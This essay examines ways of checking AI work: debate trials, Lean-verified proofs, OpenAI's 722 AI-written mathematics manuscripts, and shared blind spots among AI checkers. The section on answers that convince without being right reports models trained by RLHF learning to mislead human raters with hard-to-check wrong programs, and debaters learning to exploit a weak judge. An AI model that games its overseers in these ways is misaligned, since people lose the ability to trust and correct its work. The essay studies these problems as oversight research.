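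Early trials of debate gave mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, against 60% with no help. In other trials, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly.

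*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the debaters had no text hidden from the judges and many judges began with a mistaken belief. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. Some participants chose the statement they thought was true, read one debate, and then chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true. The researchers also used weaker AI models as judges.

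| Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Unlikely |
| People who questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | Yes |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Unlikely |
| GPT-5.2 after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Unlikely |
| Claude Sonnet 4 after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | Yes |
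| Gemma-3-4B, a small model, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Unlikely |

Debate helped people, but a single judge still ended only about eight points above the 50% expected from guessing. The people who read debates also started with lower scores than those who questioned an adviser, so they had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, one group had about 92 people and the other about 80, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the nine-point gap between their final scores.

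After a debate, 74% of the judges who were at least 75% sure of their answer were right, compared with 61% of all judges. An organisation could accept the confident judgements and send the doubtful ones for a closer look, though about a quarter of the confident judges were still wrong.

### A small program that checks every step

Mathematicians can have a program check a proof, and persuasive wording has no effect on the result. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, with every term defined, and then a person or an AI system writes the proof in Lean too. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not. A proof in Lean can also contain placeholders for unproved steps or add new axioms, so a reader has to confirm that the finished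 proof does neither.

People have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. An AI system can produce a thousand bad proofs without doing any harm, because the kernel will reject them all.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that her program sorts lists correctly, but requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. She should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, and only someone who knows what sorting is for will notice the omission.

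In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof that a machine can re-check, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean and only wants to know whether the results are true can examine the formal statements and the definitions they use and skip the proofs, which leaves much less to read.

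### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released many more results, in 722 manuscripts covering 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each problem has one main result, Lean had checked about 156 of them, leaving about 216 for human readers to check.

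The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, one because a sign error invalidated its argument and two because they relied on that argument. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI found the error in its own audit or learned of it from outside experts. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, so within a day it had withdrawn or changed 17 of the 722, or 2.4%. The share that needed changes could be higher, since nobody could have read all of them closely in that time.

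Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be right or fixable, but some proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). An expert can take weeks to review a proof in an unfamiliar style, so *κ*, the human time needed to check each output, is very high for results without a formal proof and much lower for those with one.

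Asking another AI system did not settle the matter either. The mathematician Melissa Lee gave one of the prominent results to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its response described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. Either the manuscript was wrong or the weaker model had failed to follow it. Finding out which would take the expert audit she had hoped to avoid.

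### What a passed check leaves open

A Lean proof can be correct while the paper it accompanies is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which claimed that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. Setting *x* to 0 shows the mistake, because the original expression is then 1 and the claimed factorization is −1. The chatbot quietly used the correct form, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but a reader who took Lean's acceptance as approval of the written argument would have been misled.

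In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written paper and a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's figures in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two versions differ. The paper's version of one estimate requires control of four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument.

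They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to use the paper's methods elsewhere, because the kernel has not checked them.

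Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could translate written mathematics faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, not how often a careful translator would fail on an ordinary paper, and AI can help find the mismatches. When the researchers told ChatGPT which part of the Navier–Stokes paper worried them, it found the missing derivative in less than four minutes. They then traced the difference through the code themselves.

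### When the checker makes the same mistake

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the systems have "correlated blind spots". Models learn from much of the same text, so one model's mistake may look right to the others.

Suppose *N* outputs have an error rate *e*, and *k* machines check them one after another, each finding a share *c* of the errors that it is able to see. If a share *b* of the errors is invisible to all of them, then

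errors left = *N* × *e* × (*b* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)^*k*).

Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors, and each checker finds 90% of the errors it is able to detect. If the checkers have no shared blind spot, one leaves 5 errors on average and two leave 0.5. If 10% of the errors are ones that no checker can detect, one checker leaves 9.5 on average, two leave about 5.5, and adding more never brings the number below 5. A manager who sees three machines agree may not realize that they share a blind spot, and so may believe that fewer errors remain than actually do.

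Carro and colleagues put AI judges in panels of seven, started some with a true belief and others with a false one, and let them discuss. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models and invented personal backgrounds, those who were right gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time, and those who were wrong adopted it 27.8% of the time. The researchers created these disagreements artificially, but the result suggests that a varied panel is a better check than many copies of one system.

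Using a variety of models helps only to the extent that they differ, and models from rival companies may still share training sources. Lean's kernel is a stronger check because it follows fixed rules and wasn't trained on the text that misled the model. Where no such program exists, an organisation can estimate *b* by having people work through a random sample without seeing any machine's answers, provided those people don't share the blind spot.

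### Answers that convince without being right

Mitchell and colleagues feared that training on tired users' approvals would teach agents to win approval. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a related effect in a controlled setting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People judged answers about long texts and solutions to programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each. After RLHF, the models persuaded people more often, but their answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

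Nobody had set out to make the models deceptive, but in the programming task they learned to write wrong programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried. This weakens the hope that checking work is easier than doing it, because training can make an answer harder to check without making it better. The models were small by 2026 standards and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals using current systems.

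One response is to reward models for passing a check that persuasion cannot affect, such as Lean's kernel or a thorough set of tests. Another is to train them in debate, where an opponent gains by exposing a misleading answer. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training led to less reward hacking than training on an AI system's ratings. But in another experiment, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics and also learned to exploit the judge. Debate probably reduces the problem, but the developer still relies on a judge that a clever model may learn to fool.

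### Work that has no formal test

Most work in medicine and personal advice has no equivalent of the kernel. A program can prove that a prescription stays below the maximum dose, but not that the maximum suits this patient. When someone asks whether to leave her husband, the right answer depends partly on what she wants, and there is no reference answer for testing a critic or a debater.

Much of this work contains smaller parts that machines can check. Software can compare a prescription with a list of drug interactions, or confirm that a report's figures match its sources. An AI critic can flag that a plan does not mention the patient's kidney disease. These checks are useful and leave a doctor more time for the judgement that remains. But that judgement is the hardest part, and she gets less practice at it if the machine has already written a persuasive plan. A critic trained on doctors'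 approval could also learn to raise the objections doctors like to hear.

Even with good machine checkers, people therefore need to be able to say precisely what they want and notice when a formal statement leaves part of it out. They also need to know the subject well enough to judge whether a critic's complaint is justified. A few must still be able to reach an answer without help, so that somebody can test the checkers.

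Mathematicians have begun to worry about losing these skills. Daniel Litt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". Akshay Venkatesh, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of mathematical understanding. Both warnings are forecasts. Today's experts learned mathematics before machines could do it. Their students could learn to read formal statements without proving many theorems themselves, but nobody yet knows whether people trained that way would notice a wrong definition.
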